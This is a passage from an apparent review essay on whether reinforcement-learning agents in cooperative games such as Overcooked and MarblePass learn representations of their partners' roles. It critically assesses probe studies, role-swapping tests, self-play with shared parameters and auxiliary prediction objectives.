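| SMAX, original StarCraft maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
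| Overcooked, first version | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **43.2%** | **70.3%** | **64.9%** | **81.1%** |

The agents' past influenced their actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory improved their scores in only 16, so agents evidently keep track of some things that don't improve their scores.

Memory did not help, but this does not rule out that it could have. In many of the Overcooked layouts, agents with memory scored lower than agents without it, perhaps because recurrent networks are harder to train. Agents may also have relied on the kitchen itself instead of memory, since an ingredient on a counter stays there as a reminder.

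### What the audit's percentages mean

Tessera and colleagues call their procedure conservative because they declare a property absent only if no agent showed it under any training method. But this rule also makes it easy to declare a property present. A measure with no real signal would exceed the average of its shuffled versions about half the time, and most scenarios had four combinations of algorithm and memory. If the four were independent, at least one would exceed that average about 94% of the time. They were not independent, and several scenarios did fail, but 70.3% and 81.1% are probably too high.

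The generous rule may also have exaggerated the contrast between the two versions of Overcooked, where the share of layouts in which a teammate's information helped rose from 20% to 82%. Tessera and colleagues regard this as confirmation that their measure works, because the second version deliberately hides information from one of the agents. But they did not use MAPPO on the first version, so its layouts had two chances to pass instead of four. There still seems to be a real difference, because the highest share of uncertainty that the teammate's information accounted for was between 0.03 and 0.08 in the five old layouts, and between 0.10 and 0.12 in the six new ones with hidden recipes. Even in those new layouts, though, that is only about a tenth of the uncertainty.

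A deeper problem with this measure is that private information flow should be exactly zero in every scenario. Agents in these benchmarks act separately, so each agent's choice depends only on its own history, its current observation and its own random draw. If we knew all of agent j's history, we could learn nothing more from agent i's history about what agent j will do next. Estimates can come out above zero only because they rely on limited samples and on summaries of the agents' histories.

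The measure may still be useful for a different reason. In the second version of Overcooked, the cook's history contains the recipe only as signals, which are hard for an estimator to decode, while the other agent's view contains the recipe itself. An imperfect estimator will predict the cook's actions better if it has both, which would explain why the hidden recipes show up in the results. A positive value then indicates that one agent's behaviour is related to what the other can see, but it doesn't show that either agent represents the other's point of view.

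Tessera and colleagues warn that their measures show statistical dependence rather than causation. Suppose two cooks each go to fetch a plate when they see that the soup is ready, but one sees the pot a step before the other. The first cook's past then helps predict what the second will do next, although the second would have done the same without the first. The paper is not entirely consistent about this, because it describes a positive result under its rule for influence over time as evidence of "genuine causal influence". To establish causation, researchers would have to change what one agent does and observe whether the other responds.

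Low values can also mislead. Agents that always pull the same lever depend completely on each other to succeed, yet they would fail every test in the audit, except perhaps through a chance estimation error.

### Is the task or the learner at fault?

Tessera and colleagues (2025) attribute the agents' failure to reason about each other to the design of the benchmarks rather than the learning methods. Their best evidence is that the same networks ignored their observations when paired with learning partners but used them when paired with cycling ones. The audit similarly compares three MPE tasks. Agents using the same algorithm relied little on their past when the information they needed was always in view, and more when it was not.

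This is a convincing explanation of why the agents did not use abilities they could have learned. It also agrees with the argument about fixed partners, since an agent gains nothing from knowledge that never changes its best action. But in the Prediction Game, an agent that carefully watched its partners would have scored at least as well as one that relied on a convention. The task alone therefore cannot explain what happened there, and the learning method must have favoured the convention.

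More recent work shows that the method can greatly affect how well agents play the same task with new partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write programs to play the second version of Overcooked. The models could run and revise their programs, but only with partners from the same session. With programs from other sessions, the programs averaged between 129 and 137, depending on the model, on the layout where self-play agents had fallen from 154 to −55 with new partners.

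The comparison isn't quite fair to the self-play agents, because the models were instructed to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners. A model may also make the same arbitrary choices in separate sessions, although Chirra and colleagues report that programs by different models were compatible as well. Even so, blaming only the tasks is too simple. In their own experiments, Tessera and colleagues tested just two closely related algorithms and always gave each agent a separate network, so no network had to play more than one role.

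The programs also show that coordinating with strangers is different from having a bird's-eye representation. For each layout, the model wrote a separate program for each role. The model had a description of the whole game and presumably needed to understand how the roles fit together, but the finished program for one role doesn't need to contain anything about how to play the other.

The audit did not test for this either. In one of the MPE tasks, a speaker sees which of several landmarks is the target but cannot move, and a listener can move but cannot see which one it is. The speaker can send only a few numbers to guide the listener. This task met all four of the audit's criteria, and the speaker's influence on the listener was higher than the influence between agents in the other two MPE tasks. By these standards, it is one of the best available tests of coordination.

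A listener can do its part by learning to go to the blue landmark when it receives one message and to the red landmark when it receives another. A speaker needs the same pairs in the opposite direction, from landmark to message. Tessera and colleagues could have tested whether a trained listener, moved into the speaker's role, learned the code faster than an agent that had never been a listener. They measured only how agents behave in the roles they trained for, so a listener could meet every criterion and still have to learn the speaker's role from the beginning.

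## What do agents trained only on reward encode about their partners?

A listener that has learned which landmark goes with which message may store nothing else about the speaker, or it may store a lot more that never affects where it goes. Its behaviour is the same either way, so researchers have to look at the activity inside the network to find out which is true.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one fact out of a network's internal activity. Suppose we want to know whether a role B agent in MarblePass keeps track of whether its partner has pushed the marble yet. We let the trained agent play for a few thousand steps and record its internal state h, a list of 128 numbers, at each step. We also note whether the push has happened. The probe computes

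p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here, w is a list of 128 weights, w·h is the sum of the numbers in h after each is multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the partner has pushed. We fit w and b on most of the recordings and test the probe on the rest. The agent's network doesn't change.

The probe is deliberately simple. It only computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, so if it can predict a fact accurately, the activations must already encode that fact in a fairly simple form. For example, Wijmans and colleagues trained blind navigation agents that sensed only their own position and heading, not collisions. A linear probe could still tell from an agent's internal state whether its last move had hit a wall, with 98% accuracy using the full state and 96% using only ten of its 3,072 numbers. The agents had evidently learned to detect collisions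 from forward steps that did not move them forward.

Probe scores can mislead, though. If the push has already happened in 90% of the recorded steps, a probe that always outputs "yes" is right 90% of the time. MarblePass agents also receive their partner's previous action whenever the partner is in view, so a probe might find the push in h only because the network passed its input along. Whatever h contains about the current episode came from the agent's observations. A probe can show that the agent has kept this information, but showing that the agent has put it into a more convenient form requires a comparison with the raw input.

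The agent may also make no use of a fact that a probe can read. For example, one number in h could track the partner's distance from the marble while the part of the network that chooses actions gives that number a weight of zero. A probe would read the distance perfectly, but deleting the number would not change the agent's actions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, also warns that a network may not use information that a probe reads with high accuracy.

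A high reward also does not guarantee that an agent encodes much that can be read out. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent sees a string of symbols and has to steer a hidden machine into a target state. It measures the agent's reward separately from its knowledge of the machine's state. How closely the two go together depends on the strength of the training method, how much the symbols reveal, and whether different states of the machine can merge into one.

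### What a first-person view settles

MarblePass agents see the room from their own position, which may or may not keep them from representing the other side of the task. Labash and colleagues trained the same kind of network with egocentric and with allocentric input in a food game modelled on chimpanzee experiments, which allows a direct comparison of the two.

They first removed the need to move. The network received the opening position of an episode and had to decide whether the dominant rival could see the food, and during training it was told the right answer each time. With the allocentric view, its accuracy passed 90% after four rounds of training. With the egocentric view, it reached only about 83% after twenty. (The match was not perfect, since the egocentric version used a slightly smaller world and had fewer examples.)

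When the agents had to walk to the food and learn from reward, the order reversed. Labash and colleagues varied the agents' moves as well as their view, so that some moved forward, back, left or right (egocentric moves) and others moved north, south, east or west (compass moves). Only agents with both an egocentric view and egocentric moves learned the game well. They took the food in 93% of the episodes when it was safe and left it alone in 99% of the episodes when the rival could see it. Agents with an allocentric view and compass moves took the safe food 78% of the time, and agents with an egocentric view and compass moves took it only 33% of the time.

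The last group shows that the difficulty lies in combining egocentric input with moves in compass directions. An agent that sees food ahead and can choose "forward" has an easy rule to learn. If its moves are "north" and "east", it also has to know which way it is facing, which the egocentric input doesn't include.

Labash and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the crucial fact, whether the rival could see the food. The probes could read it reliably in three of the four kinds of agent. Only one kind played well, so at least two others encoded this information and still played worse. Those agents may have had more trouble using the information to choose a route than obtaining it.

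This comes closest to the third rung on the ladder of partner knowledge, which covers a partner's goals and abilities, but the agents encoded little about their rival. Labash and colleagues doubt that the agents reconstructed the rival's view, because the reward depended only on whether the rival could see one item. They call the result "level 0" perspective taking, meaning that the agents needed extensive training on the task to do what children and chimpanzees do without any. The game has no joint goal, so it can't test the top two rungs.

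Navigation studies involve no partner, but they show more clearly that the frame of an agent's input does not determine the frame of the representation it learns. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) gave all their agents first-person images of a square room. Some agents had to find an unmarked spot that never moved, and others had to reach a red cylinder that changed place every ten trials. When agents used compass moves to find the fixed spot, many units in the network became active in one part of the room whichever way the agent faced. When agents used egocentric moves to reach the cylinder, most units responded to its distance and direction from the agent. Neither the task nor the type of move was enough by itself to produce either pattern.

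Vijayabaskaran and Cheng also tested whether the agents relied on these units. In agents that used compass moves to find the fixed spot, adding noise to the location units hurt performance more than adding it to any other kind of unit. Much of the difference between the strategies would not show in training scores. Agents with egocentric moves learned to find the fixed spot about as fast as the others but did worse from starting points they had never tried.

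Wijmans and colleagues decoded maps from their blind agents' memory that overlapped with the true floor plans by 32.5% on average. Maps decoded from a network with random weights overlapped by 12.5%, so most of the agents' overlap came from learning. Agents trained to use a transplanted memory took routes 85% as efficient as the best possible, compared with 63% for the original agents. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the target as on the way there. This is the nearest thing in navigation to a role reversal, since one agent could start from the other end and use what another had stored.

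The maps depended heavily on what training required. The agents tended to forget detours that did not help them reach the target. Agents that trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised its shortest routes and failed in every new house. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, although these agents received strictly more information. They suspect that maps emerge only when the problem has no trivial solution.

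A first-person view therefore affects which facts an agent must remember and which rules are easy to find, but it doesn't determine whether the agent builds something more general from what it sees. The view may have helped the MarblePass agents settle on a short rule, but it can't explain by itself why they gained nothing from their first role. A floor plan is also far from a bird's-eye representation of a joint task.

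### Reading a teammate's destination

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for information about teammates in a game where three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent sees where the landmarks and the other agents are, and has no memory. They used a probe to predict, from one agent's activity, which landmark another agent would occupy at the end of the episode.

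Ordinary training made the probe's task too easy. In one run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could do well by always predicting that landmark. Matiisen and colleagues therefore trained another set of agents and shuffled their order in every episode, which kept them from making fixed assumptions about one another.

In the shuffled agents, the probe predicted a teammate's final landmark with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. It did better with the first layer of the network than with the raw input, and somewhat worse with the second layer, which presumably concentrates on the agent's own actions. Predictions were better than chance from the first step and improved as the episode went on.

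Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model each other's intentions. This would belong on the third rung, since a destination is a goal. But an agent standing next to a landmark will probably end up there, and a network can predict that from distances without representing any agent's goals. It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the raw input came from training, because Matiisen and colleagues, unlike Wijmans and colleagues, did not test an untrained network. Even a layer with random weights combines its inputs in new ways, which can make some facts easier for a linear probe to read.

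They then paired agents from ordinary training with two programs, each of which always went straight to its own fixed landmark. The agent only had to go to the remaining landmark. The table gives the success rates from one training run.

| Landmark left free | Success of agent 1 | Success of agent 2 | Success of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Second | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Third | 3% | 2% | 78% |

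With their usual teammates, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With the fixed programs as teammates, they did well when the free landmark was the one they preferred most and almost always failed when it was the one they preferred least. The agents had a convention about which of them went to which landmark, so they had little need to watch the others.

The study is better evidence that preventing a convention makes agents more flexible than that agents ignore what they know about their partners' intentions. The agents that failed were the ordinary ones, but the clean probe results come from the shuffled agents, which succeeded about as often with the fixed programs as with their own teammates. Matiisen and colleagues report a similar pattern of probe results in the ordinary agents, although fixed preferences inflate those scores.

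### Partners with different abilities

A teammate's skill, unlike its position, is not visible at every step. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents rewarded only for the result of a task learn how good a partner is at each part of it.

They used small Overcooked kitchens and divided the work into two jobs, putting ingredients into the pot and serving the soup. Each partner had a fixed, pre-trained network for each job and had to wait a set number of steps between actions. The wait could differ between jobs, so a partner could be quick with ingredients and slow at serving. Waits were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in tests. The learning agent had a recurrent memory of 128 numbers, as in MarblePass, and learned by PPO. It earned reward for delivering soup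 and, early in training, some extra reward for actions that helped towards a delivery.

The main experiments also gave the agent an unusual power, an extra action that set which job its partner was working on. This made it more like a head chef than a colleague, and it gave the agent a strong reason to find out what its partner was good at. The reason can be written as a formula. Let z be the type of partner, a the agent's course of action, and u(a, z) the reward the two produce together. Averaging over partners, knowing z is worth

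E[max u(a, z)] − max E[u(a, z)], where each maximum is over a

Suppose half the partners are fast at handling ingredients and half are fast at serving, and that a team makes ten soups if the partner does its better job and four if it does the other. An agent that knows its partner's type always gets ten soups, while one that has to guess averages seven, so knowing the type adds three soups on average. It adds nothing if the same course of action is best with every partner. This was true for a role B agent waiting for a reliable script, but not for agents with cycling partners in the Prediction Game.

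Mon-Williams and colleagues compared the full version of their agent with three others: one without memory, one trained with only one partner, and one trained with varied partners but unable to set their jobs. In tests with new partners, the full version outperformed the memoryless and single-partner agents. It also did more to keep each partner on the job that partner did faster.

The researchers then recorded the internal states of the three kinds of agent with memory as they worked with 46 partners, and trained probes to predict each partner's speed at each job from those states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent spent time with its partner. They worked best on the full version of the agent, less well on agents that had trained with only one partner, and worst on agents that could not set their partner's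 job.

### How much of this is a partner model?

The probes could also partly read partners' speeds from the single-partner agents, which had no reason to learn to tell partners apart. A slow server leaves soup in the pot for longer, and a recurrent network carries traces of what it has seen whether or not they are useful. Some of the information the probes read from the full version is probably a by-product of the same kind. Comparing the full version with random numbers doesn't remove this part, but comparing it with the single-partner agents helps.

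The low scores of the agents without control fit the formula, but the probes might also have found less information because these agents had less evidence to remember. Their partners changed jobs only once, apparently halfway through each episode, so until then the agents had seen only one of the two speeds. An agent with control could try its partner at both jobs early on.

A probe might also read a partner's speed from the agent's own decisions. The full version tended to give partners their faster job, and its internal state presumably contained its latest assignment, which would be a clue to the partner's strengths. The agent must have used some information about its partner to choose the job, but it need not have estimated the partner's speed at either one. It could have followed a simple rule, such as leaving the partner in place while soup comes quickly and switching it otherwise.

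The agent normally had to wait two steps between actions. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it learned a policy that did not depend on its partner's properties. It could still set its partner's job, but this mattered less because it could do so much by itself. This result, reported in the appendix, may be the best support for the paper's main claim. The researchers chose an agent speed at which knowing about the partner was useful, and for each kitchen they kept the best of five training runs. Their results therefore show what recurrent agents can learn under favourable conditions, not what they usually learn in Overcooked.

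In a second experiment, the researchers trained agents on episodes that had a 50% chance of the partner changing at an unpredictable time. In the test, after 300 of 600 steps, they replaced a partner that was fast at the first job and slow at the second with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered in all three kitchens tested, and the agent moved its new partner mostly to the second job. The agent's internal states also shifted towards those recorded in episodes that had the second type of partner throughout. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because the internal states and the behaviour changed together when the partner did. However, it is also compatible with the simple rule about switching jobs.

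The third experiment took away the agents' sight, as Wijmans and colleagues had done. The agents received only their own position and heading and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients, and differed in how often they acted at random. Tested with six new partners in each of five kitchens, the agents delivered the following numbers of soups per episode:

| Training | Soups per episode |
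|---|---|
| Varied partners, with memory | 9.43 |
| One partner, with memory | 5.8 |
| Without memory | 1.08 |

We can learn little about partner modelling from the bottom row, because a blind agent without memory can't keep track of what it has already put in the pot and would struggle in any kitchen. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 may reflect adaptation to the helper. An agent that reaches the pot and comes away with soup has learned something about its helper without seeing it, and Mon-Williams and colleagues expected agents to take on more of the work when the helper was poor. But varied training could also produce one cautious routine that works tolerably with any helper. The paper's evidence of partner modelling in these agents is their scores, which can't show which explanation is right.

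If the blind agents did adapt, then knowing a partner's ability can be useful even to an agent that can't control the partner. These partners had only one job, so the agent couldn't assign them tasks. But it could choose how much of the work to do itself, and the best choice depended on the partner's ability.

Because speed at a job is an ability, these agents are on the third rung, or slightly below it if they relied on a rule for switching jobs. The fourth rung requires that an agent be able to do its partner's job, and knowing how fast the partner works does not show that. The agents in these kitchens could do both jobs and had probably practised both, so being able to do the partner's job would not show that an agent had learned anything about it from the partner. Testing this would require confining an agent to one job beside a partner doing the other, and then swapping them.

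Role swapping also doesn't establish what agents encode about their partners. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, simulated predators learned from reward alone to catch prey together. They mostly kept to consistent roles but sometimes swapped. The paper attributes their coordination to fairly simple rules that link situations to actions, an explanation similar to Tomasello's lean interpretation of chimpanzee hunts.

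### Do agents use what they encode?

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and observing the effect. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to simulated cars, including some trained with PPO. The study's probes predicted which of 64 squares around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

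Jeon and colleagues measured how much better a probe performed on a network's activity than on its raw input. In cars that learned by imitating recorded human driving, this gain grew with the amount of training data, up to about 10,000 scenes. The PPO cars started with a larger gain, but their lead had shrunk considerably by 10,000 scenes. They also found that the PPO network gradually put more emphasis on planning its own car's path. In both kinds of car, the signal about nearby vehicles became strong mainly in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it.

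To intervene, Jeon and colleagues took the weights that a probe had learned for a particular future position and added a multiple of them to the network's activity for the other vehicle. This made the activity resemble what the network would produce if the vehicle were heading there. A second probe then read the car's own planned path from a later layer. In the PPO cars, the plan changed in 37 of 58 cases, so later layers appear to use information about other vehicles. The test measured a decoded plan, not actual driving. All but five of the cases concerned reactions to an invented conflict, so there is little evidence that correcting a wrong prediction improves the plan. Predicting where a vehicle will go belongs on the second rung, and other drivers are not partners in a joint task.

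Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, found that as artificial agents learned to interact, part of the activity in their networks began to vary together, as it does in the brains of interacting mice. Disrupting the components responsible for this shared activity substantially reduced the agents' social actions. These components therefore matter for behaviour, but the result doesn't show what they encode. Two agents that respond to each other's movements could have matching activity even if neither represents the other's role.

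Some recent work avoids the need for probes by using agents that output their predictions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses an Overcooked agent that predicts the next state of the kitchen, and infers the partner's expected action from where the partner appears in that prediction. This tests the second rung directly, but because the agent was built to make predictions, the result can't show what it would have learned from reward alone.

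The most relevant method for MarblePass comes from a UCLA dissertation, *Learning to work with others*. Its recurrent agents learned a task that requires two participants to coordinate, and they developed waiting strategies like those of mice trained on the same task. Silencing the neurons associated with waiting affected the agents' behaviour differently from silencing those associated with starting to move. If role B agents in MarblePass have similar waiting neurons, silencing those neurons just after the switch to role A would show whether a habit of waiting had kept the agents from using their knowledge of the partner's job.

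## Can training be changed so that agents learn both sides of a task?

Suppressing an agent's habit of waiting can only reveal knowledge the agent already has. If playing role B of MarblePass gives an agent no reason to learn role A, training has to provide one, and the most direct way is to make the agent play both roles. In self-play with shared parameters, a single network controls both participants, so its weights would change in response to what happened in both roles.

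Such an agent can play either role, unlike the agents in the Help experiment. But it has practised both, so a role-reversal test can no longer show what it learned about one role by playing the other.

### One model in every role

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, applied this idea to conversation. A single language model plays every participant in a discussion, and participant i's next contribution is

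yᵢ = f(c, pᵢ)

Here c is the conversation so far, pᵢ describes the participant's role, and f is the model that all participants share. Each participant receives a reward at the end, and PPO updates the model using all participants' turns.

In one experiment, the model played Werewolf, a game in which a few hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Everyone on the winning side earned a reward, which was smaller for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played their role. In another experiment, characters with conflicting goals, such as a buyer and a seller, negotiated in pairs. GPT-5 judged the trained model better than the original, especially at seeking compromises.

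A seller who understands the buyer's position should find compromises more easily, so this could suggest that the model represents both roles. But GPT-5 also supplied the rewards during training. It rewarded good relationships and progress towards goals, which compromise tends to improve, though it did not reward compromise directly. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model in only one role for comparison, so their results cannot show whether playing both roles caused this result.

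*AgentJet* (2026) compares fixed and random role assignment for several models playing on the villagers' side in Werewolf. Random assignment gave the highest success rate, 37.0%. The models may have benefited from learning their teammates' roles by playing them, or simply from more varied experience.

### One representation or two policies?

A network that plays both roles has to know which one it currently has. Sometimes its view is enough, as it would be in MarblePass, and sometimes the designers supply a label. If k stands for the role, training maximises the average

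J = ½ · [score with k = A] + ½ · [score with k = B]

A network can do this by learning one policy for A and another for B, and using k to choose between them. Sharing weights encourages the network to reuse facts that help in both roles, such as how marbles roll, but the network doesn't have to connect the roles. In role A, it could learn to push the marble into a certain column because this leads to reward, without representing that its partner needs the marble there.

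The model in *MAWAM* (2026) controls several robot arms and receives a role label for each. When the researchers swapped the labels in two tasks in which the arms had different jobs, the success rate was 0%. The model's behaviour therefore depended on the labels, but the result is consistent both with a separate policy for each role and with an understanding of how the roles fit together. The researchers changed only the labels, so each arm had instructions for one job but the observations and position for another. We would expect even a model that understood both jobs to fail under those conditions.

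### Using one's own policy to understand a partner

An older method connects the roles by design. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents ask what goal they would have if they had acted as their partner did. An agent's policy takes three inputs: the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its best guess about its partner's goal. To improve this guess, the agent runs the same network from its partner's position and looks for

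ẑ = the goal z that maximises log π(a_partner | s_partner, z, z_self)

Here a_partner is the partner's latest action, s_partner is the state with the partner marked as "self", and z_self is the agent's own goal, which now takes the place of the other player's goal. During this search, the network's weights stay fixed and only the guess changes, usually through ten small adjustments per step.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in a game with coins of three colours. Each agent had a secret colour, and the pair did best by collecting both of their colours and avoiding the third. Agents using the method collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless colour. Other agents learned to predict their partner's next action with about 50% accuracy, but collected their partner's colour and the useless colour equally often. Predicting actions did not lead these agents to use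 their partner's goal, which illustrates the gap between the second and third rungs of the ladder.

The Door game is more like MarblePass because it has two different roles. One agent stands on a switch to hold a door open while the other goes through it to a goal. There are five doors, so the agent on the switch has to work out which one its partner needs. Raileanu and colleagues drew the players from a pool of five agents and hid their identities, which kept the agents from specialising in one role. Agents that used their own policies to infer goals won more often than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin than in the other games. Across all the games, they inferred the goal correctly in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

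This design comes close to what Tomasello and Moll require, because the agent represents its partner's role with the same network it would use to play that role itself. However, Raileanu and colleagues point out that it works in the Door game only if each agent learns both roles. An agent that had only played role B of MarblePass would have to use its network to predict what it would do on the left side of the fence, where it had never acted. The method therefore lets an agent use its knowledge of both roles, but cannot replace practice in either. It also relies on a known list of possible goals, a full view of the game and a partner that behaves like the agent itself.

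### Varying the environment

Another approach is to vary the task so much that narrow rules stop working. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, first tried this in a small game where two agents have to occupy different green squares. Agents that always train on the same grid can settle on a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". Jha and colleagues randomised the starting positions and the squares, so such a convention no longer always worked. The agents then scored 0.931 with new partners on an unseen grid, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player.

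The researchers then built a generator that could produce about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents in them for three billion steps. One network again played both cooks. These agents could still cook and deliver soup in 100 new kitchens with new partners. Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero in all 100, even those that had trained with a variety of partners.

Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in a single kitchen learn sequences such as moving to a particular cell and pressing a button, while agents trained in varied kitchens learn the structure of the task. The zero scores are good evidence for the first part. The second part is less certain, because agents might succeed in varied kitchens by following a few general rules: fetch an onion if the pot has room, fetch a plate if the soup is ready, and step aside if someone is in the way. These rules would work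 in most kitchens and with most partners. They describe the structure of cooking, but an agent following them would treat its partner as little more than a moving obstacle.

Varied environments do not always prevent conventions either. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tested the same kind of training in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The agents coped well with new goal locations but less well with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. A convention such as "meet at the northern goal" would explain this, because it works wherever the goals are. Randomising the environment removes only conventions that depend on a particular layout.

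The success of varied kitchens is compatible with the finding that six extra tasks did not help MarblePass agents learn role A, because the two experiments tested different kinds of transfer. Jha and colleagues changed the kitchen and the partner for agents that had already practised as both cooks, whereas Kovač and colleagues tested a role that their agents had never played in that game. The experiments also differed greatly in scale, with billions of possible kitchens in the first and 13 small environments in the second. Much more variety might have helped the MarblePass agents, but the Overcooked results do not show this, because Jha and colleagues never withheld a role.

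Training with varied partners can give agents a reason to learn to identify them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. Agents that trained with a mixture of opponents learned to identify them during play and ended up cooperating with one another, while agents that trained only with one other learner ended up refusing to cooperate. However, both players have the same role in this game, so an agent can identify its opponent without learning a different job.

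### Giving agents something else to predict

Designers can also reward an agent's network for storing information that its main task does not require. They do this by adding an auxiliary objective, usually a prediction:

total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ · prediction loss

The constant λ controls how much the prediction matters. What the agent learns depends on what it has to predict, as the example of a role B agent in MarblePass shows:

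| What the agent predicts | What it has to track | What it can still ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Its own next position | Its own movements | Most of what its partner does |
| The next state of the room | When its partner moves and pushes | Why its partner pushes, and how to do the same |
| Its partner's intention | What its partner is about to do | How to carry out that intention |
| Its own future reward | How soon it will get an apple | Anything about its partner that does not affect this |

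Predicting more about other agents does not necessarily improve play. In *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shang, Espeholt and colleagues (2021) trained teams in a football simulator and had each player predict its own next location. This sped up learning in most cases. It also worked better than having each player predict the positions of everyone on the pitch, which seems closer to a view from above. A weakness of the comparison is that the second kind of prediction marked only which positions would be occupied, not who would occupy them, so it left out the information that distinguishes one role from another.

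Shang and colleagues made this comparison only against the simulator's built-in opponent, which players could beat with simple tricks such as luring it offside. Against a stronger opponent, only teams whose players' networks could exchange information through an additional component began to win. Even in the same simulator, the value of information about others depended on how much the players needed to cooperate.

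For an agent with a partner, predicting the next state seems more promising. The agent from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* minimises

−log p(s′ | z, a)

where z is its internal summary of the episode so far, a is its own action and s′ is the next state. Because s′ also depends on the partner's action, the agent can predict it well only by anticipating what the partner will do. Removing this objective lowered the agent's scores with new partners, so the predictions evidently helped. But they establish only the second rung.

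### Learning from labelled intentions

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) supplied labels for 44 intentions that partners could have in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion from a pile or delivering a dish. They also sorted ten training partners into groups that played well together and trained a specialist policy to work with each group.

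When the agent meets a new partner, one network predicts the partner's intentions from its behaviour so far. Other networks predict what a member of each group would intend in the same situation. The agent adds up the differences between the first prediction and each of the others over time, then uses the specialist for the group that matches best. In six of seven kitchens, this worked at least as well as a single policy trained with all the partners. When the agents could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven.

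Ni and colleagues think a single policy often does worse because it settles on one way of playing that works tolerably with every partner. This is easier to learn than adapting to each partner, and small changes may not improve it. If so, training with varied partners may make it useful for an agent to model them without making training likely to find a policy that does.

However, the labelled intentions may not be the main reason for the success. When Ni and colleagues replaced the 44 intentions with 11, with six, or with the game's six basic actions, average scores stayed similar, although more detailed intentions did slightly better. Recognising a partner's style of movement was apparently almost enough to choose a good specialist. The agent also consists of several separate policies and a mechanism for choosing between them, so it can adapt to its partner, but nothing in the design requires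 any policy to represent how the two roles fit together.

### Predicting one's own reward

An auxiliary objective can even favour an egocentric representation. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) combined four predictions about an interaction: the other agents' next actions, their current observations, a future state, and the agent's own future reward. A learned mechanism sets the weight of each prediction. The researchers proposed the reward prediction because it makes the agent keep only information relevant to its own success.

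This is an advantage for earning reward, but not for learning another role. Suppose one partner always carries onions clockwise around a kitchen and another carries them anticlockwise, but both deliver them equally fast and the agent can work equally well with either. The mutual information between the partner's route and the agent's future reward is

I(route; R) = 0

An agent can therefore predict its reward perfectly without representing the route, but to take over the partner's job, it would need to know a route. For the same reason, predicting reward would not teach an agent which of the three marble rooms described earlier it was in.

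The agent has an incentive to represent differences between partners that affect its reward. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify an agent's opponent from the part of the network that predicted reward. In all three environments they tested, the probe did better than chance and better than a probe on an untrained network with the same structure. That part of the trained network evidently held some information about the opponents, though perhaps only enough to tell them apart.

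The combined method performed at least as well as the alternatives in most settings. All four predictions contributed, and predicting reward mattered most in two of the four environments. In a simplified form of poker, predictions of the opponent's observations and of future states mattered more, probably because the opponent could see a card that the agent could not. Of the four prediction targets, the other agents' observations seem closest to a view from the other side of the task, though they do not include which actions to take there.

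### Aligning first-person views

If each agent sees only part of a task, training could encourage teammates to represent it similarly. Wang, Hans and Ustun (2025), in *X-Ego*, developed a way to do this using 124 hours of video from professional matches of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. Their network turns each player's first-person video into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists similar for teammates at the same moment, and different for opponents or for other moments. Wang and colleagues then tested whether one player's video was enough to predict which of 23 areas of the map contained teammates or enemies.

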